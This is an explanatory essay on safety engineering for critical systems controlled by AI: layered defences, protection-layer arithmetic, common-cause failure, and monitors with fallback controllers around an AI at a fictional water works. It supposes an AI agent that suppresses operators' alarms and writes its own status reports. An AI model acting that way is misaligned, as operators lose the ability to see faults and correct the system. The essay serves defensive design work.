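# Defence in Depth and Separation of Duties for AI-Controlled Critical Systems

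## Safety principles borrowed from nuclear plants, banks and computer security

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can harm people, property or the environment. Power grids, chemical plants and aircraft belong to the class, and so do water treatment works, which appear in the list of such systems in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Engineers protect these systems on the assumption that any part, program or person will sooner or later go wrong. Four principles carry much of that protection:

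- **Defence in depth** puts several successive safeguards between a fault and its harm, so that harm requires more than one to fail.
- **Least privilege** gives each user or program only the access its task needs.
- **Separation of duties** divides a sensitive task so that no single party can both carry it out and approve or conceal it.
- **Multi-party authorisation** lets an action go ahead only when two or more authorised parties agree.

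All four principles date from times when people, or programs they had written line by line, controlled the systems. AI models now recommend actions in critical systems and in some places take them, so it matters which failure each principle was meant to address.

### Defence in depth

Reactor engineers took their safety terms from the military, and at first they spoke of "lines of defense". Safety committees of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US regulator at the time, sorted them into three groups: features that made a reactor inherently safe, physical barriers such as containment buildings, and active systems that shut the reactor down and cooled it. The experts never agreed on how much weight to give each group. According to Wellock (2016), a historian at the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the phrase "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared in 1958,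 when it was used for plutonium extraction at the Hanford site. The AEC's chairman applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress.

The reasoning behind defence in depth is slightly older than the phrase. WASH-740, a 1957 AEC study of major reactor accidents, assumed a run of failures bad enough to destroy the core. It argued that the public would still be safe unless "two additional lines of defense" also failed (recounted in NRC, 2016). This is an unusual way to argue for safety because it assumes the worst failure at the outset and then counts the defences that remain.

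The standard account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually cited as INSAG-10 and written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It starts from the four barriers that hold in the radioactive material of a water-cooled reactor: the fuel itself, the cladding around it, the boundary of the coolant circuit and the containment. These barriers also need protection, because pressure inside a containment building, for example, can burst it. INSAG-10 therefore sets out five levels of defence, each of which comes into play when the level before it fails.

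| Level | Aim | What does the work in a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design with wide margins, sound construction, trained staff |
| 2 | Catch abnormal operation and bring it back to normal | Automatic limits on power, pressure and temperature; regular testing |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | The protection system, which starts the safety systems; accident procedures |
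| 4 | Keep a severe accident from getting worse | Staff restoring cooling with whatever equipment still works |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Sheltering, evacuation, control of food |

Early versions of the list had only three levels, the last roughly Level 3 above, and it grew in response to accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 drew attention to human factors and to managing accidents already under way. Chernobyl in 1986 drew attention to off-site planning, weak regulation and poor safety culture. *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017) dates the first description of all five levels to 1988. The method in the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still covers the same five.

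People who borrow the idea can easily overlook two conditions in the 1996 report. First, the levels must be independent, so that a human or mechanical failure at one does not spread to the next. If levels share a cause of failure, the protection that remains can be calculated, and it is often disappointingly small. Second, spare levels do not justify running the plant with one missing, so an operator may not switch off a safeguard just because four others remain.

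People do not always follow these conditions when they use the term. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, concluded that engineers and regulators had not used or defined the term consistently, even within the nuclear field. The NRC's glossary entry *Defense-in-depth* provides a short test. It calls for independent and redundant layers "so that no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". Three filters that all depend on the same AI model would probably fail this test.

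INSAG-10 also divides work between machines and people. It calls for automation in the first phase of an accident, to make the plant less vulnerable to human error, and for trained people in the later phases, because a person with enough time and information can respond sensibly to a situation that nobody planned for. An AI model acting as the operator does not fit easily into either role. It is automatic, but nobody has fixed its behaviour in advance as an engineer does with a trip switch.

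### Least privilege, divided duties and the second key

Under least privilege, every program and every user has only the permissions needed to do its job. An airline's booking clerk, for example, can change the reservation of a passenger who gives a name, but cannot print the list of everyone on the flight. The principle comes from the first computers that many people used at once, where a faulty program or a malicious user could damage everyone else's work. *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that Jerome Saltzer drew up five design principles in 1974 from his experience with Multics, an early time-sharing system. A year later, he and Michael Schroeder expanded them into a tutorial that security engineers still cite.

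The principle limits what a dishonest or careless clerk can reach. It also helps investigators after an incident, because they need to examine only the few programs and people that had the relevant permission.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list also includes separation of privilege, the principle that a lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way, with one key for the customer and one for the bank. Once the two keys are in different hands, no single accident, trick or breach of trust can open the box. In a computer, the "keys" can be any two conditions, and different programs or organisations can control them. When separate parties control them and each must consent, this is multi-party authorisation.

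The best-known form of multi-party authorisation is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. It guards against a single officer who is disturbed, bribed, threatened or mistaken. In a US missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule also covers maintenance, where each person must know enough about the task to notice when the other does something wrong.

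Separation of duties comes from bookkeeping. A clerk who takes in cash and also keeps the ledger can pocket a payment and falsify the ledger to hide the theft. Firms therefore give the cash to one employee and the ledger to another, and have a third compare the ledger with the bank statement. Each can act without the others' consent. The arrangement protects the firm because a theft leaves a mismatch in a record that the thief cannot alter.

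Collusion defeats both the two-person rule and the divided ledger. If the cashier and the bookkeeper agree to split stolen money, the books will still balance. Both arrangements also rely on the two people having separate minds, with different weaknesses and temptations, which is a fair assumption about two employees but much less obvious for two copies of one AI model.

### The system that runs a plant and the system that stops it

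To see where an AI could sit in a plant, it helps to know how engineers arrange the machinery. They call the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology, and they commonly describe it with a scheme called the Purdue model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies, sets the scheme out from the bottom up:

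- **Level 0, field devices:** the sensors that measure the process and the actuators, such as pumps and valves, that change it.
- **Level 1, local controllers:** small industrial computers that regulate one piece of the process automatically. The common type is the programmable logic controller.
- **Level 2, local supervision:** the screens and software through which operators watch and adjust a single process or line.
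- **Level 3, site-wide supervision:** systems for the whole site, including the "historian", a database of past measurements.
- **Levels 4 and 5, business networks:** the ordinary office and company computers.

Much of the traffic between these levels is measurements going up and set-points coming down. A set-point is the target value that a controller tries to hold, like the temperature set on a thermostat.

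The layers of an industrial control system pass commands down to equipment, but they are not layers of defence. A bad set-point can travel from an office computer through every layer to a pump if each device passes it on. Process engineers call a safeguard a *protection layer* only if it can stop a hazard by itself, regardless of what caused the hazard or what the other safeguards do.

Nuclear safety practice therefore distinguishes control from protection. The control system runs the process continuously, holding pressure, acidity or dose near the target. The protection system is idle most of the time and stops the process when a measurement crosses a limit. NRC guidance for smaller nuclear facilities gives monitoring reactivity, pressure and pH as examples of control functions, and shutting the reactor down at once (a "scram") and starting the safety systems as examples of protective functions.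 In the five levels of INSAG-10, automatic controls act at Level 2, before the process reaches the protection limits, and the protection system acts at Level 3.

Designers of hazardous plants keep control and protection systems separate because the failure of a sensor or computer shared by both can start an accident and disable the response to it. Criterion 24 of the US rules for power reactors covers this, under the title "Separation of Protection and Control Systems" as listed by CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations. The criteria became final in 1971, according to the NRC. The NRC's guidance for smaller facilities, however, starts from the view that most of them can keep the risk to the public acceptably small without isolating the shutdown system from the rest. How much separation is justified depends on how bad the accident could be.

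Whether an AI model sits in the control system or the protection system matters more than its Purdue level. If a model in the control system errs, the protection system is still there as a backup. A model in the protection system has much less backup, and engineers expect far higher reliability there. The National Academies compare a 5 per cent error rate, which is excellent on a standard image-recognition test, with safety software whose critical parts must have failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because a single mislabelled picture does not amount to an accident and the image test is old, but it explains why some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning outright.

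### Four roles for an AI

CISA's guidance defines AI broadly enough to include the fixed rules that have run factory controllers for decades. The difficult cases are models that learn from data, which can be used in four distinct roles.

An *adviser* produces information or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. Typical examples are models that use data from a plant's historian to predict when a machine will need maintenance, or that spot early signs of a fault and alert the operator. Vendors also build such models into their equipment, for instance to predict how a power grid's frequency will move. Judging by CISA's table of uses, this appears to be the usual role in industry today, but the table mixes established uses with potential ones and names no plants, so it can't be used to count deployments. Nearly all the plant-floor uses it lists produce output for a person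 to read. The exception is at Level 1, where some modern controllers run small trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state.

A *chooser of set-points* picks the target value, and an ordinary controller then holds it. In 2018, Google announced a system like this for cooling its data centres. A learned model selects the cooling settings, and the local control system checks each instruction against its own limits before acting on it. CISA's table has no entry for this role, which suggests that it is still uncommon in critical infrastructure.

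In the third role, *direct controller*, the model's output moves the actuators, and no person or conventional controller chooses the action. Self-driving cars are the obvious example. The National Academies use the car industry's scale, which runs from Level 0 (the human does all the driving) to Level 5 (the car drives itself anywhere), and place most cars now on the road between Levels 0 and 3. Driverless taxis from companies such as Waymo operate at Level 4, which means they drive without human intervention, but only in set areas and conditions.

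Cars also show that control and protection can be hard to separate. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov point out in *Mitigating potential deviations* that a learned component in a vehicle may plan the journey, or may serve as a "sensor" in a safety channel, for example to detect obstacles. In the second case, the protective function itself depends on machine learning. A chemical process is often easier to protect, because an instrument can measure the dangerous quantity, whereas no simple gauge can detect a pedestrian.

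The newest role is the *agent with tools*. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives a task in plain language and calls tools such as a web browser, a file system or a compiler in a loop until the task is finished. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor are current examples. These agents are widespread in software work but rare near machinery. CISA typically places large language models, the technology behind most of them, at Levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant.

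However, that distance from the machinery depends on permissions, which can change. An agent on an engineer's workstation can reach any plant system that the engineer's account can. Christodorescu and colleagues apply defence in depth to this problem, arguing that making the model harder to mislead is worthwhile but seldom enough, so a robust system also needs fixed, predictable checks outside the model. They are less confident about least privilege, because nobody knows what access an agent needs until a user makes a request, and the next request may require different access.

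### The water works

A fictional water-treatment works, with illustrative numbers, makes the four principles easier to compare. The works adds chlorine to kill germs before the water goes out to a town. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much makes the water harmful. An AI agent reads the plant's measurements and sets the dose, which is normally 0.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The water is unsafe above 5 mg/L, which is ten times the normal dose, so one misplaced decimal point could raise the dose to that limit.

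The agent writes a set-point, and a local controller runs the dosing pump to match it. The agent therefore holds two of the four roles, because it is an agent with tools and its most consequential tool is choosing the set-point. It also works much closer to the machinery than language models usually do today.

The works also has three safeguards. Operators watch the readings and can overrule the dose. An interlock, a simple automatic device, stops the dosing when measured chlorine crosses a limit. A diversion valve can keep water that is already over-chlorinated out of the town's mains. The agent, the controller and the operators' routine adjustments belong to the control system, while the interlock and the valve belong to protection. If all of these failed, the works could still warn the town not to drink the water, which is the equivalent of the IAEA's fifth level.

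Suppose now that the agent orders a dose well above 5 mg/L.

- With *defence in depth*, the interlock stops the pump, and if the interlock is broken the valve diverts the water. The bad order went out, but the harm needed further failures.
- With *least privilege*, the agent's account can change the dose and nothing else. It cannot raise the interlock's limit or hold the valve shut.
- With *separation of duties*, the agent proposes doses while a different party keeps the record of what the pump delivered and compares it with the orders. The agent cannot make an overdose disappear from the log.
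- With *multi-party authorisation*, a dose outside the usual range waits until two operators have agreed to it.

Each of these safeguards leaves a gap that another may cover. Least privilege does not prevent the overdose, because the agent has permission to set the dose. The separate record may reveal the mistake only after people have drunk the water. Requiring two operators to approve the dose does not help if both accept the agent's figure without checking it. The interlock does not depend on anyone's judgement, but it needs an accurate chlorine reading, and it will not react to a wrong dose that is under the limit.

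## How protection layers reduce risk and how shared causes undo it

Process engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often every safeguard at a plant such as the water works will fail on the same occasion. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), engineers at a 1997 conference agreed that the method needed a book, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety published one in 2001.

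### From one bad order to an accident rate

LOPA takes one accident scenario at a time. A scenario starts with an *initiating event*, such as a bad order from a controller, and ends in harm if every protection layer then fails. Purdue University teaches this as a simplified event tree, in which the engineer follows only the branch where everything goes wrong. The work goes in five steps:

1. Estimate how many times a year the initiating event happens.
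2. List the safeguards that could stop this scenario, and strike out any that do not qualify as protection layers.
3. Give each remaining layer a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when it is needed.
4. Multiply the frequency by all the probabilities.
5. Compare the result with the accident rate that the owner or the law will tolerate, and add protection if it is too high.

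In symbols, with *f* for the yearly frequency of the initiating event:

accident frequency = *f* × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Engineers often use the reciprocal of a layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), called the risk reduction factor, so a layer with a PFD of 0.01 has a factor of 100. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and multiplying them is valid only if the initiating event and the layer failures are independent, as Primatech's *layers of protection analysis* explains. Strictly, each PFD should be the probability that a layer fails *given* that the initiating event has happened and the other layers have already failed. If the events are independent, engineers can ignore that condition and use the layer's ordinary PFD.

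A safeguard must therefore pass certain tests before engineers include it in the calculation. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, sets a minimum of three tests and warns that engineers often misapply them.

- **Effective:** the safeguard prevents the harm when it works as designed. The diversion valve has to close before the over-chlorinated water has passed it.
- **Independent:** it does not rely on the other layers or on whatever caused the scenario.
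- **Auditable:** someone can check, from tests and records, that it performs as well as the calculation assumes.

A safeguard can count as a protection layer in one scenario but not in another. The interlock, for example, protects against too much chlorine but not too little.

The audit matters because the PFD depends partly on maintenance. Suppose an interlock breaks without warning once in 50 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the interlock is out of action about 1 per cent of the time and its PFD is 0.01. If staff test it only once in five years, the PFD rises to about 0.05 with the same hardware.

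### One faulty analyser

Suppose the AI agent at the water works orders a harmful dose once every ten years (0.1 times a year). Operators fail to respond to the high-chlorine alarm one time in ten, the interlock fails one time in a hundred, and the diversion valve fails one time in ten. The last two columns of the table show the frequency that remains after each layer.

| Event | Assumed value | Independent layers, per year | Shared analyser and filtered alarms, per year |
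|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders a harmful dose | 0.1 a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Operators do not respond to the alarm | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The interlock fails | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| The diversion valve fails | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

If the layers are independent, the town can expect one overdose every 100,000 years (0.00001 a year). With the interlock alone, it could expect one every 1,000 years (0.001 a year).

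The last column describes a works where one chlorine analyser feeds both the agent and the interlock. When the analyser starts to read low, the agent raises the dose and the interlock does not trip. The agent also filters the operators' alarms to spare them false warnings, and it suppresses the high-chlorine alarm because the alarm contradicts the analyser. Only the diversion valve, which has its own sensor, still protects the town. The resulting frequency is 0.01 a year, or once in a century, which is a thousand times higher than before, although each device breaks down no more often.

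The figure of 0.01 assumes that the analyser causes every harmful order. If it causes only one in ten, the analyser contributes 0.001 a year and all other causes contribute 0.00009, because the interlock works against them but the filtered alarm is still missing. The total, about 0.0011, is still more than a hundred times the original estimate. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from one uncommon fault, so a more reliable interlock would hardly help.

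### What an ordinary control system may claim

The first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, prohibits designers from also using a safety device, such as an analyser, for ordinary control if its failure would upset the process and create a need for the protection that depends on it, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2003). Designers most often consider sharing sensors and valves.

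The standard also bars engineers from assuming that the control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, unless they have built it to safety standards. This is about once in 11 years, which most companies round to 0.1 a year. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the US committee for such standards since 1994, says on his consultancy Kenexis's podcast that this limit draws more complaints than any other part of the standard. At that rate, a plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, and most plants see fewer. He defends the limit partly because people change control loops, for example by switching them to manual, without the formal review that a safety system gets.

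A second limit applies when engineers count a control system function as a protection layer. The 2003 edition required its risk reduction factor to be below 10, and the 2016 edition allows a factor of up to 10, so its PFD can be no lower than 0.1. The lowest of the four grades for a purpose-built safety function covers factors from 10 to 100, and the highest reaches 100,000. The interlock in the example has a factor of 100, which puts it at the top of the lowest grade.

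The 2016 edition also limits how many layers engineers may count within the control system. As Marszal reads the rule in another Kenexis episode, they may count one if the control system caused the problem, and two if something else did. In his example, a failed control loop stops the flow of liquid through an industrial heater's tubes. The engineer may count either the operators' alarm or an automatic cut in the flame, but not both, if they run through the same control system as the failed loop. Similarly, the alarm and the diversion valve at the water works cannot both count if both depend on the system through which the agent acts. Counting only one of them raises the estimated accident rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 a year.

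The IEC wrote the 2003 limits for conventional controllers and did not mention AI. The limits for an AI controller should be at least as strict, and probably stricter. AI agents are too rare near machinery to have built up the kind of record that may make 0.1 a year look pessimistic to people with long experience of valves and transmitters. The worked example therefore uses 0.1 as the most favourable figure the standard would permit, though nobody has measured the actual rate.

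A worn valve sticks at an unpredictable moment, but an AI model that misreads a certain pattern of measurements will probably misread it every time. IEC calls this second kind of fault *systematic*, meaning that only a change to the design or the way of working removes it, and notes that engineers usually cannot quantify the risk. The agent's error rate then depends on how often the plant meets the conditions that the model misreads, and that rate could jump with a change of season or a model update.

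If the agent erred once a year instead of once every ten years, the accident rate with independent layers would be ten times higher, at 0.0001 per year. At much higher error rates, multiplication no longer gives the right answer. If the agent ordered a harmful dose every few days, one of those orders would soon follow any interlock failure, so the accident rate would depend on how often the interlock breaks rather than on the share of time it spends broken. This is why the measure in the standard for safety functions in continuous use is dangerous failures per hour.

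A designer who wants to claim a better figure for the agent has to treat it as a safety-critical controller and build it to the full standard. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why this is hard. Engineers verify critical software largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Where they can give only weak assurance for one component, another component, such as a simple guard they can check thoroughly, has to compensate.

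The safety case for the water works should therefore rest on the layers around the agent. A more accurate agent still helps, because those layers have to act less often. A separate AI model that watches for strange readings might be credited with reducing risk by a factor of up to ten, like any other function of an ordinary control system. The agent's own checks on its doses should get no credit, because whatever leads it to choose a wrong dose is likely to make the check fail too.

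### The beta factor

Installing a second analyser removes the obvious shared part, but two analysers can still fail together. In Marszal's example, two flow sensors have separate connections to the same pipe, and dirty fluid can plug both. At the water works, two analysers might drift because one technician calibrated both with the same bad solution.

Reliability engineers commonly describe this partial sharing with the *beta-factor model*. Let *q* be the chance that one device fails on demand, and let β be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause affecting all the devices at once. The remaining failures are independent. For two devices:

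chance that both fail ≈ β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If each analyser fails with probability 0.01 and a tenth of those failures are shared, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the second is (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081. The probability that both analysers fail is therefore about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 if their failures were fully independent. Adding the second analyser reduces the probability of failure by a factor of about nine instead of 100.

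A third analyser of the same type barely helps. The coincidence term almost vanishes, but the shared term stays at 0.001, so the total cannot fall below that however many copies are added. To lower β, designers must make the devices less alike or keep them further apart, for example by using a different measuring method, a separate sampling point and another calibration routine. A shared computer sets a similar limit. Marszal's calculations show that two control-system layers sharing only a central processor can together reach a risk reduction factor of 100, but not 1,000.

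The model is crude because it treats a shared cause as disabling every copy, and because β is usually estimated from past failures or a checklist of design features. It also suits accidental failures better than attacks, because an intruder may look for a password or network connection that several layers share. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added a separate security risk assessment for deliberate attacks.

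### Identical software in nuclear plants

For a design fault in software, β can be close to 1. If two computers run the same program and receive the same triggering input, both will make the same mistake. Two AI models can also share errors, even when their code differs.

The nuclear industry has worried about common-cause failures since before it used much software. In 1969 the US regulator asked reactor manufacturers to look for single causes that could disable several safeguards. Staff at its successor, the NRC, now use *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) when they review applications involving digital systems. It includes identical copies of software in redundant channels and hidden dependencies between connected systems among the conditions that can leave a plant open to common-cause failure.

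The NRC does not ask applicants to defend a value of β for a software defect. Its staff hold that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such a failure is, although engineers can work out what it would do. An applicant therefore supposes that the failure has happened and examines how the plant would respond. The policy has four points:

1. The applicant assesses the defences of the whole facility, in as much depth as the risk warrants.
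2. The applicant analyses each supposed common-cause failure, either with realistic assumptions about the state of the plant or with an approved method of weighing risk.
3. The applicant shows that the plant can reasonably prevent or limit the failure, or that it adds no significant risk. If a failure is significant and nothing else deals with it adequately, the plant must have a *diverse means* of protection, which the same cause is unlikely to disable.
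4. The main control room has separate displays and manual controls for the most critical safety functions, unless the applicant proposes another approach that is equally safe.

The diverse backup can be simple. It may perform a different function from the one that failed, and an operator may start it by hand if there is enough time. It need not meet every requirement for safety equipment if it is good enough to do the job. But two channels are not properly diverse if they share a power supply, memory or an engineering tool whose failure could affect both. By the same reasoning, a plant should be wary of letting one AI coding agent write the software for both a controller and its interlock.

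An applicant can use testing instead of diversity, but only if the design is simple enough. The tests must cover every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change of operating mode. A small trip unit with eight on-off inputs has 256 input combinations, before counting sequences. A 20-word instruction drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. Testing a language model this thoroughly is impossible, and it would be difficult even for a smaller neural network that takes many continuous measurements as input.

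The NRC's reviewers also look for failures in which equipment acts when it should not. An operator may take longer to sort out a safety system that starts only partly but wrongly indicates success than one that does nothing. An AI agent that both operates the equipment and writes the status report could cause the same confusion.

The Commission relaxed its policy in 2023 to allow more use of risk analysis and, in some cases, designs without a diverse automatic system. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) describes an international effort in which regulators all recognised the need for defence in depth and diversity but accepted different ways of showing that a plant had enough of both.

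### The backup that failed with the original

In a well-known case from the blackout of 14 August 2003, a backup in a power company's control room failed for the same reason as the system it had replaced. The blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. It left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

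FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble started, ran its alarm program on one server and kept another as a backup. The program stopped working at 2:14 p.m. because two processes had changed the same data at the same moment and corrupted it, which sent the program into an endless loop (The Register, 2004). Operators received no more alarms and did not realise why.

Unprocessed events piled up, and at 2:41 the main server failed. The system automatically moved all its programs to the backup, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later, according to the official findings quoted in eWeek's *Blackouts Begin at Home*. At 3:08 staff restarted the system and it seemed to recover, but nobody tested the alarms, which were still not working, according to a timeline published by the Santa Fe Institute. Without alarms, operators did not know that three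 high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees.

Bloomfield and colleagues call the lack of diversity a key factor in the blackout. The backup could take over from a broken machine, but the fault was in the program, and the backup received the same program in the same broken state. This type of backup also takes over only when something detects a failure. FirstEnergy's alarms had been down for 27 minutes before the main server failed and triggered the transfer to the backup. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 warns engineers not to treat a "hot backup" controller as independent of the one it replaces.

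Different alarm software on the second server might have escaped the fault, but a much simpler check that the alarms were working could also have helped. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a 2004 report by the North American Electric Reliability Council, found that FirstEnergy had no way to detect that its alarms had failed. Its support staff remained unaware of the problem for 40 minutes, and even then they knew only that a server had gone down. The failures also went beyond software. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider outage by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

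An AI agent that filters alarms poses the same danger. An empty alarm screen looks the same to an operator whether the plant is healthy or the filter has stopped working.

### When another layer makes things worse

When layers can fail together, adding more may not help, because each new safety device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) about plants so complicated that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and trouble spreads faster than people can understand it. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in such plants sooner or later.

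In Bloomfield and Rushby's aircraft example, engineers who add a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay must then consider what happens when that system fails. Layers can also hide faults. If the interlock stops every bad dose without alerting anyone, the town's water stays safe, but managers may never learn how often the agent gets the dose wrong.

OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, makes a similar argument about AI safety. Extra layers make a system harder to reason about, so mistakes in its safety argument become more likely. A capable attacker may also get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, in which case one very strong layer would be better. A commenter replied that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a good one sometimes fails, not as an excuse for weak barriers. OscarD answered that limited budgets still force designers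 to choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones.

Safety engineers have partial answers to Perrow. Bloomfield and Rushby describe hazard analysis as a loop in which engineers check each new safeguard for new hazards until the design stops changing. IEC 61511 requires engineers to look for states that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as several units venting to the same flare at once. Neither approach guarantees that they will find every interaction. Other researchers study how well-run organisations, which they call high reliability organisations, operate hazardous technology with few accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this view and Perrow's as complementary.

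Perrow's objection applies most strongly to layers that are complicated or closely connected to the rest of the plant. A second AI model that reads the same data as the agent and exchanges messages with it adds many possible interactions, while a mechanical limit on the dosing pump's speed adds very few. The beta-factor model also supports the objection, because it predicts almost no extra protection from a third identical analyser, which still adds wiring and maintenance.

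Hidden faults have a more direct remedy. IEC 61511 requires plants to track how often their safety functions have to act and to compare this with the original assumptions. In the example, the agent orders a harmful dose once in ten years and operators miss one alarm in ten, so a harmful dose should reach the interlock only once in a century. If the interlock trips twice in the first year, the agent errs or the operators miss alarms far more often than the designers assumed. The works then has to recalculate its accident rate, even though nobody has drunk unsafe water.

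## Interlocks, monitors and fallback controllers that do not depend on the AI

The interlock at the water works stops the dosing pump on a chlorine reading alone, so it works the same way whichever AI model sets the dose. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that the safety of systems with AI components should rest mainly on devices of this kind. In what they call the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with "guards", simpler mechanisms that people can check thoroughly. Supporters of the opposite view, the trustworthiness perspective, try to make the AI model itself reliable enough through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Many designs mix the two to varying degrees.

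### Why testing the AI is not enough

A critical system may fail only rarely. In civil aviation, a failure that could bring down an airliner should not happen in the combined working life of all aircraft of one type, which can amount to a billion flights. With an average flight of 90 minutes, that means no more than about one such failure in a billion hours.

Testing alone cannot show this. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Evidence for a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies tested at once, it would take more than a century. The water works needs a similar standard. Its layers, if independent, together achieve a rate of one overdose in 100,000 years, or roughly one in a billion hours. No practical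 test could show that the agent alone achieves this rate.

Airliners meet the standard because engineers also examine how their software is designed and built. Suppose this work makes them 95 per cent confident that a program contains no faults. If the program then runs for 10,000 hours in testing without failure, they can predict about 100,000 more hours without failure, which may be enough for the few aircraft that fly in the first year. Experience from that year supports the prediction for the next year, when more aircraft are flying.

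Engineers cannot start with that confidence in a learned model. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the model does well on its examples, but nobody has a strong method for guaranteeing that it will do well on similar cases. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to particular concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this falls some way short of the understanding that assurance requires.

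A guard reduces what engineers have to prove. They cannot show that a model's commands are safe in every circumstance, but a simple device can often check whether the plant is safe at a given moment. If engineers can verify that device by ordinary methods, they need to assume little about the AI to show that the whole system is safe.

The argument is strongest where the permitted failure rate is very low. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing may be enough for AI whose mistakes do little immediate harm, provided that the tests are a random sample of real operating conditions, which ordinary AI benchmarks are not. For instance, a hundred simulated waterworks running in parallel could cover a total of ten years of operation in about five weeks. If the agent gave no harmful orders in that time, it would have an even chance of giving none in the next ten years. However, the simulations would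 need the right mix of seasons, sensor faults and unusual days, and staff would have to repeat the test after every model update.

Better methods could also weaken the claim that nobody can examine a learned model. Supporters of "Guaranteed Safe AI" hope to prove limits on an AI system's behaviour using a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this covers only three of the eight steps in ordinary safety engineering and does not explicitly include searching for hazards. They are harsher about safety plans that rely on adjusting the AI model itself, for example by further training, which they say "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

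### A monitor with a simpler controller in reserve

An interlock has a fixed limit and a single action. A more capable guard predicts the effect of a command and keeps a second controller ready to take over. Lui Sha described this design, the Simplex architecture, in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) writes that its purpose is to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

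*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody has been able to verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast program may rearrange a list but not alter its items, and a simple checker confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the user always gets a correct list.

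Physical plants seldom allow such a check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a dose or a steering angle is the correct one. Sha's solution is to check something easier. A command of unknown quality is safe to carry out if the plant will still be within the range that the simple controller can handle. At short intervals, the system goes through these steps:

1. The complex controller, which may be an AI model, issues a command.
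2. The monitor predicts the state that the command will produce, using a model of how the plant behaves.
3. The monitor checks whether that state belongs to the *safe set*, the states from which the backup controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on.
4. If it does, the command goes to the plant unchanged.
5. If it does not, the backup controller's command goes instead.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) puts the same rule in symbols. In slightly simplified form, with *x* for the present state of the plant:

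command sent = *u*(AI), if the state predicted from *x* and *u*(AI) is in the safe set; otherwise *u*(backup)

The safe set is smaller than the set of states that break no limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. Where engineers cannot easily determine the safe set in advance, the monitor can calculate what would happen if a known backup action, such as full braking, began from the predicted state.

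Another kind of filter changes the AI's command only as much as safety requires, without switching to a backup. At the water works, if the AI called for too large an increase in the dose, the filter would reduce it to the largest safe increase.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple parts, the simple parts run in time, and they work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. None of these properties depends on how good the AI is, so engineers can replace the AI without verifying the safety mechanism again, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, because they see the monitor as extra protection and not as a substitute for a sound design.

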